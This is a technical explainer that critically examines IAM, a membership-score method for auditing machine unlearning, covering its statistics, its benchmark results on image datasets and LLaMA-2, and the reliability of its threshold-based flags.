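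The estimated scores also do not reach 0 or 1, and the size of the gap depends on the standard deviation. The example assumes the same standard deviation at every level, but with several shadow models it should narrow along the path, since all the paths meet at the original model's response. If it fell evenly from 1 at level 1 to 0.25 at level 4, the three scores would be 0.07, 0.32 and 0.996. If it were 2 at every level, the completely forgotten photograph would score 0.18 and the fully fitted one 0.83. A retained sample can therefore have an estimated score well below 1 even if the model fits it as well as it did before unlearning.

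An over-forgotten photograph gets a lower score than a correctly forgotten one. Under the original assumption of a standard deviation of 1, the photograph would score less than 0.001 if the unlearned model gave it only 0.05, compared with 0.085 if the unlearned model matched the shadow model exactly.

### Bounding the response

The response has no upper limit, which creates a new problem for samples with very high confidence. Suppose the shadow model's confidence on an easy photograph is 0.99, the unlearned model's is 0.999 and the original model's is 0.9999. The responses are 4.60, 6.91 and 9.21, so the unlearned model appears to have lost half of its fit, although its confidence differs from the original model's by less than 0.001.

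Wang and colleagues therefore use a bounded response,

r̃ = −log(ε₁ − log(p + ε₂)),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive constants, typically 0.01 and 0.00001. When the loss is much larger than 0.01, ε₁ makes little difference. When the loss is much smaller, ε₁ dominates and the response levels off. The other constant, ε₂, prevents the response from falling without limit as the confidence approaches 0. With these values, every response lies between −2.44 and 4.61.

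| Confidence | Response | Bounded response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.83 | −0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.91 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 4.51 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 4.60 |

On the bounded scale, the unlearned model in this example is 88% of the way from the shadow model to the original, which is more sensible than 50%. But the bound also shrinks the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 from 2.31 to 0.60, which makes it harder to tell apart the samples for which the logarithms were useful.

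Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one easy image, to which the tested model gives a confidence of 0.99. The image's score was 0.31 using the unbounded response with 128 shadow models and 0.67 using the bounded response with one shadow model. They call the second score more reasonable. The example is weak evidence because it changes both the response and the number of shadow models, and because they do not give the image's true score.

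### How one shadow model can be enough

One shadow model can serve for every sample because none of the original model's training data is used to train it. The tester can therefore train the shadow model before any deletion request arrives. For each of the three image datasets, Wang and colleagues set aside 20,000 images for shadow models and trained the original model on other images.

A single model gives only one response to each sample, though, so there is no standard deviation to compute across models. IAM instead uses the standard deviation of the shadow model's responses across different samples. Wang and colleagues call this the "variance trick" in their conference slides. Its mathematical support is Popoviciu's inequality, which limits the variance of any quantity confined to an interval to a quarter of the interval's squared width. Because the responses are all bounded by the same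 interval, the same limit applies to the variance across samples and the variance across models.

That does not show that the two variances are close. With the typical constants, the interval is 7.05 wide, which limits the variance to 12.4 and the standard deviation to about 3.5, so one standard deviation could be 0.5 and the other 3. A model's responses vary across samples partly because some samples are easier than others. This source of variation is absent when many models respond to one sample, so the substitute should usually be too wide, which pulls the estimated scores away from 0 and 1. This may partly explain why retained samples score well below 1 even in retrained models.

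The centre of the spread is uncertain too, because it depends on which shadow model the tester has. If another shadow model had given the photograph in the worked example 0.80 instead of 0.60, the score for the unlearned model would have been 0.26 instead of 0.38. Research on membership inference suggests that such differences matter for individual samples. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that the training samples detected by attacks using shadow models vary considerably from run to run. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* compared 12 runs with identical settings and listed the most exposed 1% of samples in each, about 500. The 12 lists together contained 1,153 different samples, even though the overall rankings were similar.

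According to the instructions for IAM's published code, *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* (2025), one shadow model is acceptable for a quick setup or initial testing, but this "does not account for variance across shadow models". The instructions typically recommend training ten and averaging over them. The main accuracy figures that Wang and colleagues report for a single shadow model are averages over ten random choices of that model, so an operator who trains only one may get one that performs worse than average. Training ten would be safer for a decision about one person's photograph.

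Training the shadow models takes nearly all of the time. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that on CIFAR-100, training one shadow model took 41 minutes, running one model on the data took 45 seconds, and computing the IAM scores with eight shadow models took three seconds. Wang and colleagues concede that training even one shadow model can take more computation than exact unlearning. The method saves computation only if the operator reuses the shadow model for many deletion requests.

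A shadow model is also an imperfect stand-in for the retrained model. If an operator removes every cat photograph, the retrained model has no examples of cats, but the shadow model has learned to recognise cats from its own training images. The shadow model's confidence is then too high a reference point, and IAM can give a low score to a cat photograph that the unlearned model still fits slightly. If the shadow model instead generalises less well than the retrained model would, for instance because it trained on fewer images, the unlearned model is more confident than the shadow model even on samples it has completely forgotten, and their scores are too high.

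### Online and offline versions

So far we have described the online version of IAM, which uses the original model as the fitted end of the path. "Online" has a different meaning here than for membership inference attacks, because the tester does not train any new models for a query. The original model has already fitted every sample in its training set.

An outside auditor may lack access to the original model, and the operator may no longer have a copy. For these cases, Wang and colleagues offer an offline method that replaces the original model's response with the shadow models' average response to their own training data. They found the offline version about as accurate as the online version on the image datasets.

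The substitute is an average over many samples, so it ignores differences in how well a model can fit each one. Suppose the original model's confidence on a difficult photograph was only 0.95, a response of 2.97, while the average fitted response is 4.60. If the shadow model's confidence is 0.60 and the unlearned model's is still 0.95, the online version correctly places the photograph at the fitted end of the path. The offline version places it only 59% of the way along, as if unlearning had removed much of the model's fit to it.

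### Adapting the score to language models

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) instead of a single probability to the correct class. Wang and colleagues therefore define its confidence in a passage as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity. These values are much lower than for images. Most training text has a confidence between about 0.03 and 0.1, and most unseen text is below 0.03, so the hard cases lie near 0 instead of near 1.

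IAM replaces p with 1 − p before computing the response, so that the response is sensitive in that region. Without the bound, this increases the difference between the responses at confidences of 0.03 and 0.10 from 0.42 to 1.24. The replacement also reverses the order, so better-fitted text has a lower response. IAM corrects this at the end by subtracting the score from 1.

Wang and colleagues tested this version on LLaMA-2 7B, which they had fine-tuned on BBC news articles. Rather than train a shadow model, they used CroissantLLM, an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on English and French text. This saves compute, but CroissantLLM differs from LLaMA-2 in size, design and training data, so its confidence in an article only roughly approximates the confidence LLaMA-2 would have without training on that article. If the larger model predicts unseen news better than the smaller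 one, IAM will count some of that general skill as remaining fit. This could help explain why articles left out of the fine-tuning still scored well above 0.

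## How closely do the scores follow the real degree of forgetting?

A sample's true membership score can't be measured directly, so Wang and colleagues tested IAM on models for which they could argue what the score should be. They retrained models without some of the samples, whose true score is therefore 0. They also built a series of partly trained models to imitate partial forgetting, and assigned each one a score between 0 and 1.

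### Separating forgotten samples from retained ones

In the retraining experiment, Wang and colleagues removed 500 random samples from a training set, retrained the model, and scored both the forgotten and the retained samples. They did this for ten forget sets per dataset. They used one shadow model at a time and averaged the results over ten choices of shadow model.

The table compares IAM with LiRA and with RMIA, a 2024 attack that compares a sample's likelihood ratio with those of other samples. All three used the original model and one shadow model. The table also includes a simpler test based on the loss alone, which needs no shadow model.

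| Dataset | Model's test accuracy | AUC, loss alone | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | AUC, IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 86% | 68.2% | 68.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 63.2% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 95% | 52.1% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 60.5% |

IAM had the highest AUC on every dataset, about three percentage points above the better of the two attacks. But on CIFAR-10 it ranked a forgotten image above a retained one in about a third of pairs.

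The AUC falls as test accuracy rises, because a model that generalises well treats forgotten samples much like retained ones. Suppose a test used only whether the retrained model labels a sample correctly. The model labels nearly all retained samples correctly, but on CIFAR-100 it mislabels about 28% of the forgotten ones. The test can separate those from retained samples but does no better than chance on the other 72%, so its AUC would be 0.28 + 0.72/2, or 64%. On CIFAR-10, the model mislabels only about 6% of the forgotten images, and the same calculation gives 53%. The model's confidence adds information, but confidence on forgotten and retained samples also overlaps more when the model generalises well. Test accuracy isn't the only factor, since CIFAR-10 and Purchase have almost the same accuracy but differ by more than six points in AUC.

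More computation helps only a little on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment on ordinary membership inference, Wang and colleagues gave each method 254 shadow models, half of them trained on the sample being tested. LiRA, RMIA and IAM all reached an AUC of about 72%. This agreement suggests that the model's outputs contain little further information about membership. The tested models had trained on only half of the training set, which probably made the task easier, so the limit may be lower for a model trained on all of it.

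When the operator removes a whole class, the task is almost trivial. IAM's AUC was at least 99.99% on all four datasets, but the loss alone did equally well, because a model that has never seen a class gives it almost no probability. LiRA's AUC was only 71% on CIFAR-10. Removing a tenth of one class made the task about as hard as removing random samples did, and IAM's AUCs were between 65% and 89%.

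In the 2024 version of their work, Wang and colleagues did not consider the AUC a meaningful measure, because two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many samples they identify with near certainty. They instead reported the share of forgotten samples that a test identifies when it may mislabel only one retained sample in 100,000. For UnleScore, their earlier method, this share was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100 after the removal of random samples. At that error rate, an operator using UnleScore could not have confirmed the deletion of the other 86% of the CIFAR-10 images, although retraining had removed them all. In the 2025 version, they called the AUC ideal for this task because it takes every sample into account. Both arguments are reasonable, but a test with a good AUC may still be unable to confirm that a particular sample was forgotten.

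IAM's AUC is higher than UnleScore's on the two image datasets but almost five points lower on the Purchase shopping records. In the 2024 experiments, UnleScore had an AUC of 65% on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 65% on Purchase, also after the removal of 500 random samples. The comparison is rough because the models come from different experiments.

### Imitating partial forgetting

Retrained models test only the two ends of the scale. To get models in between, Wang and colleagues used partial learning as a substitute for partial unlearning:

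1. Start with a shadow model, which has never trained on the original model's training set.
2. Train it on that set until its training and test accuracy match those of the original model. This usually took more than 100 epochs, or passes through the data.
3. Save 20 checkpoints at equal intervals along the way.
4. Give every training sample a true score of i/20 at the i-th checkpoint, so 0.05 at the first, 0.5 at the tenth and 1 at the last.

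Ten shadow models gave 200 checkpoints. Wang and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the assigned and the estimated scores, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The comparison included UnLeak, which trains a classifier on the differences between the outputs of original and unlearned shadow models.

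| Dataset | LiRA | RMIA | UnLeak | IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Purchase | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

IAM came first again, though its lead over UnLeak was small. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. For IAM, this share is about half on CIFAR-100, less than a quarter on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Purchase.

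RMIA's negative result on CIFAR-10 means it tended to give lower scores to the more thoroughly trained checkpoints. Wang and colleagues report that RMIA and offline LiRA produced a few unusually high scores and many low ones. They conclude that these attacks work mainly on fully fitted samples and miss the gradual change before samples are fully fitted. RMIA had slightly outperformed LiRA at separating forgotten from retained images on the same dataset, so an attack that succeeds at that task can still fail to track the degree of forgetting.

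### Is partial learning a fair stand-in?

The assigned scores depend on the checkpoint, not on the sample. At the tenth checkpoint, all 30,000 CIFAR-10 training images have a "true" score of 0.5, whether they show an ordinary truck or a truck from underneath. But models fit some images much sooner than others. The correlations therefore show how well IAM detects that one model has trained for longer than another, but not whether it correctly ranks two images within the same model. An operator needs that ranking to find the samples that unlearning missed.

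Equal amounts of training don't improve the fit equally, because loss usually falls quickly at first and then slowly. This unevenness alone doesn't affect a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it matters if fitting stops early. Suppose a model fully fits every sample by the fifth of 20 checkpoints. The real score is then 1 at the last 16 checkpoints, while the assigned score keeps rising from 0.25 to 1. A perfect test would give those 16 checkpoints the same score, so its correlation with the assigned scores would be only about 0.70. IAM's correlation of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 may therefore understate how well it follows the real degree of fit.

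Two other features of the design could make the results look too good. The shadow model trains on the whole training set at once, so it also gets better at recognising trucks in general. Its confidence on one truck photograph would rise even if that photograph were missing from the data. IAM would count this improvement as fit to the photograph, and the assigned score would rise at the same time. The design also shares IAM's assumption that a partly unlearned model lies on a path from a shadow model to the original one.

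Real unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, may not retrace the steps by which the model learned a sample. Adding noise to parameters, for example, can damage the model's fit to a sample without reversing those steps. None of the 200 checkpoints went through such a process. Sun and colleagues also argue that a model's internal features represent unlearned samples differently from samples it never saw, so membership tests, which distinguish training data from unseen data, may misjudge unlearned samples. If they are right, good results on retrained and partly trained models may not carry over to approximate unlearning.

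### The graded experiment with UnleScore

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried another way to create known degrees of forgetting. They retrained a CIFAR-10 model on five of the ten classes. Then they fine-tuned it with a small learning rate on four of the missing classes in turn, for 10 epochs on the first, 20 on the second and so on. This gave six levels of unlearning, from 0 for the five retained classes to 5 for the one class the model never trained on.

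Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The correlation with these levels was 0.83 for UnleScore, 0.03 for LiRA (even with 128 shadow models), and 0.07 for the difference between LiRA's results on the original and unlearned models.

The gap is striking, but it is hard to interpret because the class with the most epochs was also the last one the model trained on. Fine-tuning on new data tends to make a model forget what it learned before, so by the time of the test the model had lost some of its fit to the first class. UnleScore might have ranked the four classes in the same order even if each had received the same number of epochs. Training the classes in a random order, or all together with different numbers of repetitions, would have separated the effect of epochs from the effect of order.

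Whole classes are also the easiest case. When a model first trains on photographs of cats, it fits those photographs and also learns to recognise cats it has never seen. The correlation of 0.83 therefore reflects how well the model learned each class, and does not measure how UnleScore would rank individual photographs within a class.

### When the shadow model does not match

An operator may have to use a shadow model trained on older or different data. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the shadow data of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have the same ten classes but differ in details such as lighting, background and the age of the cars.

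| Data under test | Shadow data | IAM's AUC | IAM's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 64.8% | 0.469 |
| CINIC-10 | CINIC-10 | 71.0% | 0.647 |
| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 0.641 |

The losses are small, but the mismatch between the datasets is small too, since CIFAR-10 images make up about a fifth of CINIC-10. Unless the researchers removed these images, a shadow model trained on random CINIC-10 images may even have trained on some of the CIFAR-10 images under test.

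Another experiment added 5,000 CINIC-10 images to the training set of a CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuned the model, and then removed 500 of the new images. IAM's AUC was 88%, compared with 87% for RMIA and 81% for LiRA. IAM's AUC was much higher than the 67% for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, probably because the model generalised less well to the unfamiliar CINIC-10 images.

IAM's AUC also stayed stable when the shadow model had a different architecture from the tested model. On CIFAR-100, the tested model was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and the AUC was stable even with shadow models of the older VGG type that classified only about half of the images correctly. LiRA was more sensitive to such changes. However, a weak shadow model can raise all the scores without changing their order much, and the AUC would not reflect this. These experiments therefore support using a mismatched shadow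 model to rank samples, but not to compare their scores with a fixed threshold.

The choice of curve matters more than any of these mismatches. On CIFAR-100, IAM's AUC was 91% with the Gumbel curve and 88% with a normal distribution, but only 64% when Wang and colleagues estimated the distribution's shape from the data instead of assuming one. That is worse than using the loss alone, which gave 81%. One shadow model provides too few responses to estimate the shape reliably, so the method depends on a good assumption about it.

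LiRA is designed to use many shadow models, so its results with a single one are also weak evidence of how well it can work. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) proposes A-LiRA, a version that needs less computation. It trains one model with the sample and one without, then runs both on many altered copies of the sample to obtain a spread of responses. IAM obtains its spread from other samples instead. However, Wang and colleagues tested LiRA with up to 128 shadow models that had not trained on the sample, and on CIFAR-100 it still performed worse than IAM with one shadow model.

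### Results on a language model

For the test on LLaMA-2 7B, Wang and colleagues split BBC news articles published after the model's release into short passages. They fine-tuned one model on all the articles and another without a randomly chosen third of them. IAM separated the left-out passages from the retained ones with an AUC of 93.6%, compared with 93.0% for LiRA and 92.8% for RMIA. Ranking passages by loss alone gave 87.5%. A classifier given only the words of each passage reached 54%, so differences in vocabulary explain little of the result.

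The partial-forgetting experiment used checkpoints saved every 50 steps of fine-tuning. IAM's rank correlation was 0.509 and RMIA's was 0.508, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. LiRA's was 0.425. Min-K% Prob, the test behind the PrivLeak score, had an AUC of 87.8% but a rank correlation of only 0.17, so it is another test that separates the two groups fairly well but measures the steps between them poorly.

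Wang and colleagues also tried two prompts that imitate unlearning without changing the model's parameters, so every true score should stay at 1. One told the model to respond as if it did not know the news articles. The other placed a garbled copy of each passage before the passage itself. IAM's average score for the supposedly forgotten passages was 0.90 with the first prompt and 0.91 with the second, so it correctly showed that the model had forgotten nothing. The second result is less convincing because the garbled copy may raise the model's confidence by helping it predict the passage.

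### Independent comparisons

The conference used the archived copy of IAM's code, *Unlearning_Inference_IAM*, to check that the code was available. This is a weaker standard than having other researchers reproduce the results.

In 2026, Sun and colleagues compared IAM with several other tests on retrained models. They removed a random 5% or 10% of the training data and used 16 to 64 shadow models. A false negative is a training sample that the test classifies as unseen, and a false positive is an unseen sample that it classifies as training data. The last column shows the share of forgotten samples that IAM classified as unseen, which should be 100% after retraining.

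| Model and data | Share removed | False negatives | False positives | Forgotten samples recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 13% | 13% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 18% | 18% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 55% | 52% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 87% | 64% | 64% |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 5% | 82% | 82% | 38% |
| Vision transformer, CINIC-10 | 10% | 57% | 53% | 41% |

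Several of the numbers are hard to believe, but if they are right, IAM works well in the first two rows and is useless or worse in the others. Random guessing would give error rates of about 50%, so a test with both error rates at 82% must contain real information that someone has read the wrong way round. Reversing its answers would reduce both error rates to 18%. Sun and colleagues also list identical IAM results for ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on CINIC-10, which suggests a copying mistake.

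The good results are puzzling too. False positive and false negative rates of 13% each imply an AUC of at least 76% on CIFAR-10, more than Wang and colleagues achieved with 254 shadow models. Sun and colleagues report no false positives for LiRA on the same data, yet LiRA classified 12% of the forgotten images as training data. The retrained model had trained on neither the forgotten images nor the unseen ones, and the forgotten images were chosen at random, so the two rates should be about equal. Sun and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which estimates the forgotten share of a whole group and is weaker on single samples. Their comparison is a reason to test IAM on more architectures, but not good evidence that IAM fails on them.

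*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) calibrated several membership inference attacks on a retrained model, then used them to judge how closely two approximate unlearning methods, SFR-on and SalUn, matched retraining. SFR-on came closer under some attacks and SalUn under others, so an operator's choice between the two methods could depend on which attack they used.

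## How do thresholds turn scores into flags, and when are the flags wrong?

Once every training sample has an estimated score, Wang and colleagues use two thresholds to decide which samples need attention. They flag a forget-set sample as under-unlearned if its score is above δ1, a value near 0, and a retain-set sample as over-unlearned if its score is below δ2, a value near 1. With δ1 = 0.1 and δ2 = 0.78, a deleted cat photograph with a score of 0.38 is flagged, as is a stranger's retained photograph with a score of 0.70, but a retained photograph with a score of 0.85 is not.

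Estimated scores never quite reach 0 or 1, so thresholds at those values would flag every sample. Moving the thresholds inwards avoids this, but any fixed threshold can still produce false flags, which mark a sample as wrongly unlearned even though the unlearned model treats it as the retrained model would.

### Setting the two values

Wang and colleagues set δ1 to 0.1 on the grounds that their original models had fitted more than 99% of the training data. For δ2 they used a formula:

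δ2 = C − test accuracy.

If a model generalises well, a shadow model is almost as confident as the original on many samples. This lowers the estimated scores of retained samples, so the threshold has to be lower too. Wang and colleagues tried seven values of C, from 1.0 to 2.0, on retrained models and chose 1.5 because it best separated proper unlearning from over-unlearning. They leave the theory behind this choice to future work.

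| Dataset | Test accuracy | δ2 | Average score of retained samples in retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 0.78 | 0.81 ± 0.16 |
| CINIC-10 | 86% | 0.64 | 0.72 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 0.56 | 0.65 ± 0.16 |
| Purchase | 95% | 0.55 | 0.62 ± 0.15 |

The formula follows a real pattern, since the retrained models' average score plus the test accuracy is between 1.53 and 1.59 on all four datasets. But there was little room in the choice of C, because the next value they tried, 1.6, would have put δ2 above that average score on every dataset.

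Wang and colleagues used retrained models both to choose the constant and to validate the thresholds, so there was no independent test. The formula also requires a test accuracy, which has no direct equivalent for a language model that predicts text.

### Applying the rule to retrained models

Retrained models are correct by definition, so every flag on one of their samples is false. The average score of their retained samples is above the threshold, but only by 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues compare the threshold with the average score of all retained samples after each unlearning method, and that margin may be enough for this use. They suggest that an operator can also apply the threshold to one sample at a time. But a threshold just below the average then flags a large share of samples, because many scores are below average.

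The estimated share of predictions below the threshold depends on what the ± figures mean. Wang and colleagues describe them as the spread across trials, calculated by averaging the scores within each of 100 runs and taking the standard deviation of those averages. But they interpret the figures as the spread of individual predictions. For example, they infer from one method's large deviation that up to half of its predictions for retained samples could be below the threshold.

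The second reading, that the figures describe the spread of individual scores, is more plausible, because an average over tens of thousands of samples should not change much between runs. A bell curve with the CIFAR-100 figures puts 43% of scores below 0.78. Scores can't exceed 1, so the real distribution is probably lopsided, and a curve with that limit gives about 35%. At that rate, the rule would flag more than 10,000 of the 29,700 retained images in a model that has nothing wrong with it. On the other three datasets, the bell curve gives about 30%. If the figures instead describe the spread of averages, the rule would classify about two in five correctly retrained CIFAR-100 models as over-unlearned as a whole.

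The lower threshold looks much safer when the forget set consists of whole classes, which is the easiest case. In that case, the forgotten samples of retrained models had an average score of 0.01 or less on all four datasets. Scores are higher when the forget set is a random selection, because the retrained model still recognises many of the forgotten samples.

The LLaMA-2 experiment used a random forget set. Its average score in the retrained model was 0.33 ± 0.18, more than three times the threshold δ1 = 0.1. If the ± figure is the standard deviation across passages and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 90% of the passages score above δ1, and an operator using this threshold would conclude that unlearning had failed on them.

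For random removal from the image classifiers, the AUC sets a minimum for the number of false flags. Suppose the rule falsely flags a share a of the forgotten samples and a share b of the retained ones in a retrained model. Any forgotten sample without a flag scores at most δ1, and any retained sample without a flag scores at least δ2. Since δ1 is below δ2, every such pair is in the right order, so

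(1 − a)(1 − b) ≤ AUC.

IAM's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 67.1%. If 5% of the retained images get false flags, then the share of forgotten images without false flags, 1 − a, is at most 0.671/0.95, or 0.71, so at least 29% of the forgotten images get false flags. The same calculation gives at least 36% on Purchase but only 4% on CIFAR-100. At that 5% rate, these minimums hold for any choice of δ1 and δ2, so only a better score could lower them.

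### An easy sample that fails either way

Suppose a shadow model gives an ordinary truck photograph a confidence of 0.97, and the original model gives it 0.99. As with the unusual photograph in the earlier example, there are five levels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and we use the unbounded response. The responses are 3.491 for the shadow model and 4.600 for the original, so the levels are only 0.277 apart. For each level, q is the probability that the unlearned model's response exceeds a random response from that level.

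| Level (weight) | Mean response | q if the confidence is still 0.99 | q if it has fallen to 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.491 | 0.873 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 3.769 | 0.824 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 4.046 | 0.759 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 4.323 | 0.675 | 0.196 |
| Weighted score | | 0.75 | 0.32 |

If the photograph is in the retain set and the model fits it exactly as before, it scores 0.75 and is wrongly flagged on CIFAR-100, because that is below the δ2 threshold of 0.78. If it is in the forget set and the model has forgotten it perfectly, it scores 0.32 and is wrongly flagged for under-unlearning. The bounded response makes this worse because it brings the two scores closer together, to 0.70 and 0.41. Such photographs are common. More than a quarter of the training images that Wang and colleagues tested had an average shadow confidence of at least 0.9.

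In the extreme case, the shadow model and the original model give a photograph the same confidence, so all the levels coincide and the score is 0.57 whether the photograph is retained or forgotten. The better a model generalises, the more samples have scores close to 0.57, which may explain why the retained samples' average falls from 0.81 on CIFAR-100 to 0.62 on Purchase. Wang and colleagues lower δ2 to allow for this but keep δ1 at 0.1, although the same effect raises the scores of forgotten samples.

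The truck photograph would pass δ1 only if the unlearned model's confidence fell below about 0.945. Models that never trained on the photograph have a confidence of 0.97, so an operator who kept unlearning until the flag disappeared would cause over-forgetting.

Harder samples can be falsely flagged too. The unusual photograph, with a shadow confidence of 0.60, scores 0.085 if the unlearned model matches the shadow model exactly. But its score passes 0.1 once the unlearned model's confidence exceeds about 0.64. If retrained models vary as much as the example assumes, about 38% of them would exceed 0.64 by chance.

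An operator could correct for the narrow range of easy samples without training another model. Running IAM with the original model's response in place of the unlearned model's gives the score for perfect retention, and using the shadow model's response gives the score for perfect forgetting. The operator can then rescale each sample's score so that these two values become 1 and 0. For the truck photograph, 0.75 would become 1 and 0.32 would become 0. Rescaling also magnifies errors in the score, about twice as much for the truck photograph as for the unusual photograph, because the truck's range is about half as wide. If both models give a sample the same confidence, the range is zero and the sample's score carries no information.

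### Why most flags on retained samples can be false

Suppose an operator removes 500 of 30,000 training images, and the test falsely flags 5% of properly treated samples, a far lower rate than those above. Even if unlearning harmed none of the 29,500 retained images, the test would flag 1,475 of them.

If unlearning did harm some of the images, the share of flags that are correct is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f],

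where π is the share of samples with a real error, t is the share of those errors that the test catches, and f is the false-flag rate. Suppose unlearning harmed 1% of the retained images, or 295, and the test catches 80% of them. It then produces 236 correct flags and about 1,460 false ones, so only one flag in seven is correct. In the forget set, real errors may be much more common. If half of the 500 images are under-unlearned, the same test produces 200 correct flags and about 12 false ones. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence on a forgotten image in this case than on a retained one, even though the test is equally accurate on both.

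*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* measured the same effect for ordinary membership tests. The researchers chose thresholds on shadow models to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%, then applied them to other CIFAR-10 models trained with standard measures against overfitting. The actual rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the target. On average, 91% of positive results were correct when one candidate in ten was a training sample, and 67% were correct when one in a hundred was. For models trained without the measures against overfitting, the figure at one in a hundred was 95%, so flags were again less reliable for models that overfit less.

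The flagged samples also changed from run to run. Across the study's 12 identical runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 different samples at least once, but only 367 in every run. Selecting a fixed share of the highest-ranked samples instead picked 2,280 at least once and 368 in every run. The ranking was steadier than the flags because many samples were so close to the threshold that small changes in confidence moved them across it. An operator with time to examine a few hundred samples should probably choose those with the most extreme scores rather than rely on a threshold.

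### Choosing the error rate first

Wang and colleagues choose the thresholds and accept whatever false-flag rate follows. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026), a study of removing one person's identity from a face generator, instead chooses the rate and derives the threshold from it. Its test checks whether a generated face still matches that person. Before trying any unlearning method, the researchers compared 23,856 pairs of real photographs of different people. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of the pairs, or 238, would pass as the same person, and kept it fixed for all evaluations.

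The equivalent for membership scores is to take the thresholds from a retrained model. The operator sets δ1 so that only 5% of the forgotten samples score above it on that model, and δ2 so that only 5% of the retained samples score below it. This accounts for easy samples because both distributions include them. The operator would have to retrain at least once, but could then reuse the thresholds for later requests of the same kind. However, the LiRA results show that thresholds may not transfer well between models.

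Cut-offs can also come from data the model never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use such a test to decide whether a language model has memorised a passage:

1. Collect N control passages that the model did not train on, matched to the tested passage in source, format and length.
2. Score the controls and the tested passage in the same way.
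3. Compute p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the tested passage) / (N + 1).
4. Claim memorisation only if p is at or below the chosen false-positive rate.

With 999 controls and a rate of 5%, the tested passage has to score higher than the 50th-highest control. If the passage was not in the training data and the matching is good, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough controls. The smallest possible p-value with N controls is 1/(N + 1), so a test at the 1% level cannot flag anything with only 50 controls.

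For unlearning, the controls would be held-out samples similar to the forget set, and a forget-set sample would be flagged if it scored higher than nearly all of them. This does not work with the online version of IAM, because the original model never fitted the held-out samples, so both ends of their path would reflect generalisation. The offline version uses an average fitted response instead, so it could score forget-set samples and controls in the same way. For over-unlearning, the controls would have to be samples that a model has properly retained, not held-out samples.

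Cooper and colleagues also warn that a score below the cut-off is not evidence against memorisation. The test limits false positives but not false negatives, so the absence of a flag does not show that the model has forgotten a forget-set sample.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

Testing 29,500 retained samples at a 5% error rate each still gives 1,475 false flags. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. A sample would then need a p-value of about 0.0000017 or less to be flagged, and the operator would need some 590,000 controls for any sample to reach a value that low.

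A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add this to existing membership tests. They sort the n p-values from smallest to largest and multiply each by n divided by its rank. If a result further down the list is smaller, it replaces any larger ones above it. The example below has five samples.

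| Rank | p | p × 5/rank | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

At the 5% level, four samples would be flagged without the adjustment and two are flagged with it. The method can still miss isolated errors in a large set. With 9,999 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. At least 59 of the 29,500 retained samples would have to reach it before any were flagged, so the method would miss a single badly damaged photograph.

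In tests on CIFAR-10, the share of flags that were false mostly stayed below the chosen level. It was 14.5% for LiRA at a level of 15%, on a test set where half the samples had not been in the training data. Zhao and colleagues describe this as close to their guarantee, but their theorem sets a stricter limit of 7.5%, which is the chosen level multiplied by the share of samples that were not in the training data. The excess suggests that the theorem's assumptions did not quite hold, perhaps because the calibration scores came from substitute models rather than the model under test.

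They also tried the method on models unlearned by retraining shards, the exact unlearning approach of Bourtoule and colleagues, and report that it controlled the share of samples wrongly flagged as not unlearned. If unlearning has worked on every sample tested, any flag is false, so with a 5% limit on that share, the test should produce no flags at least 95% of the time.

### Looking for outliers among retained samples

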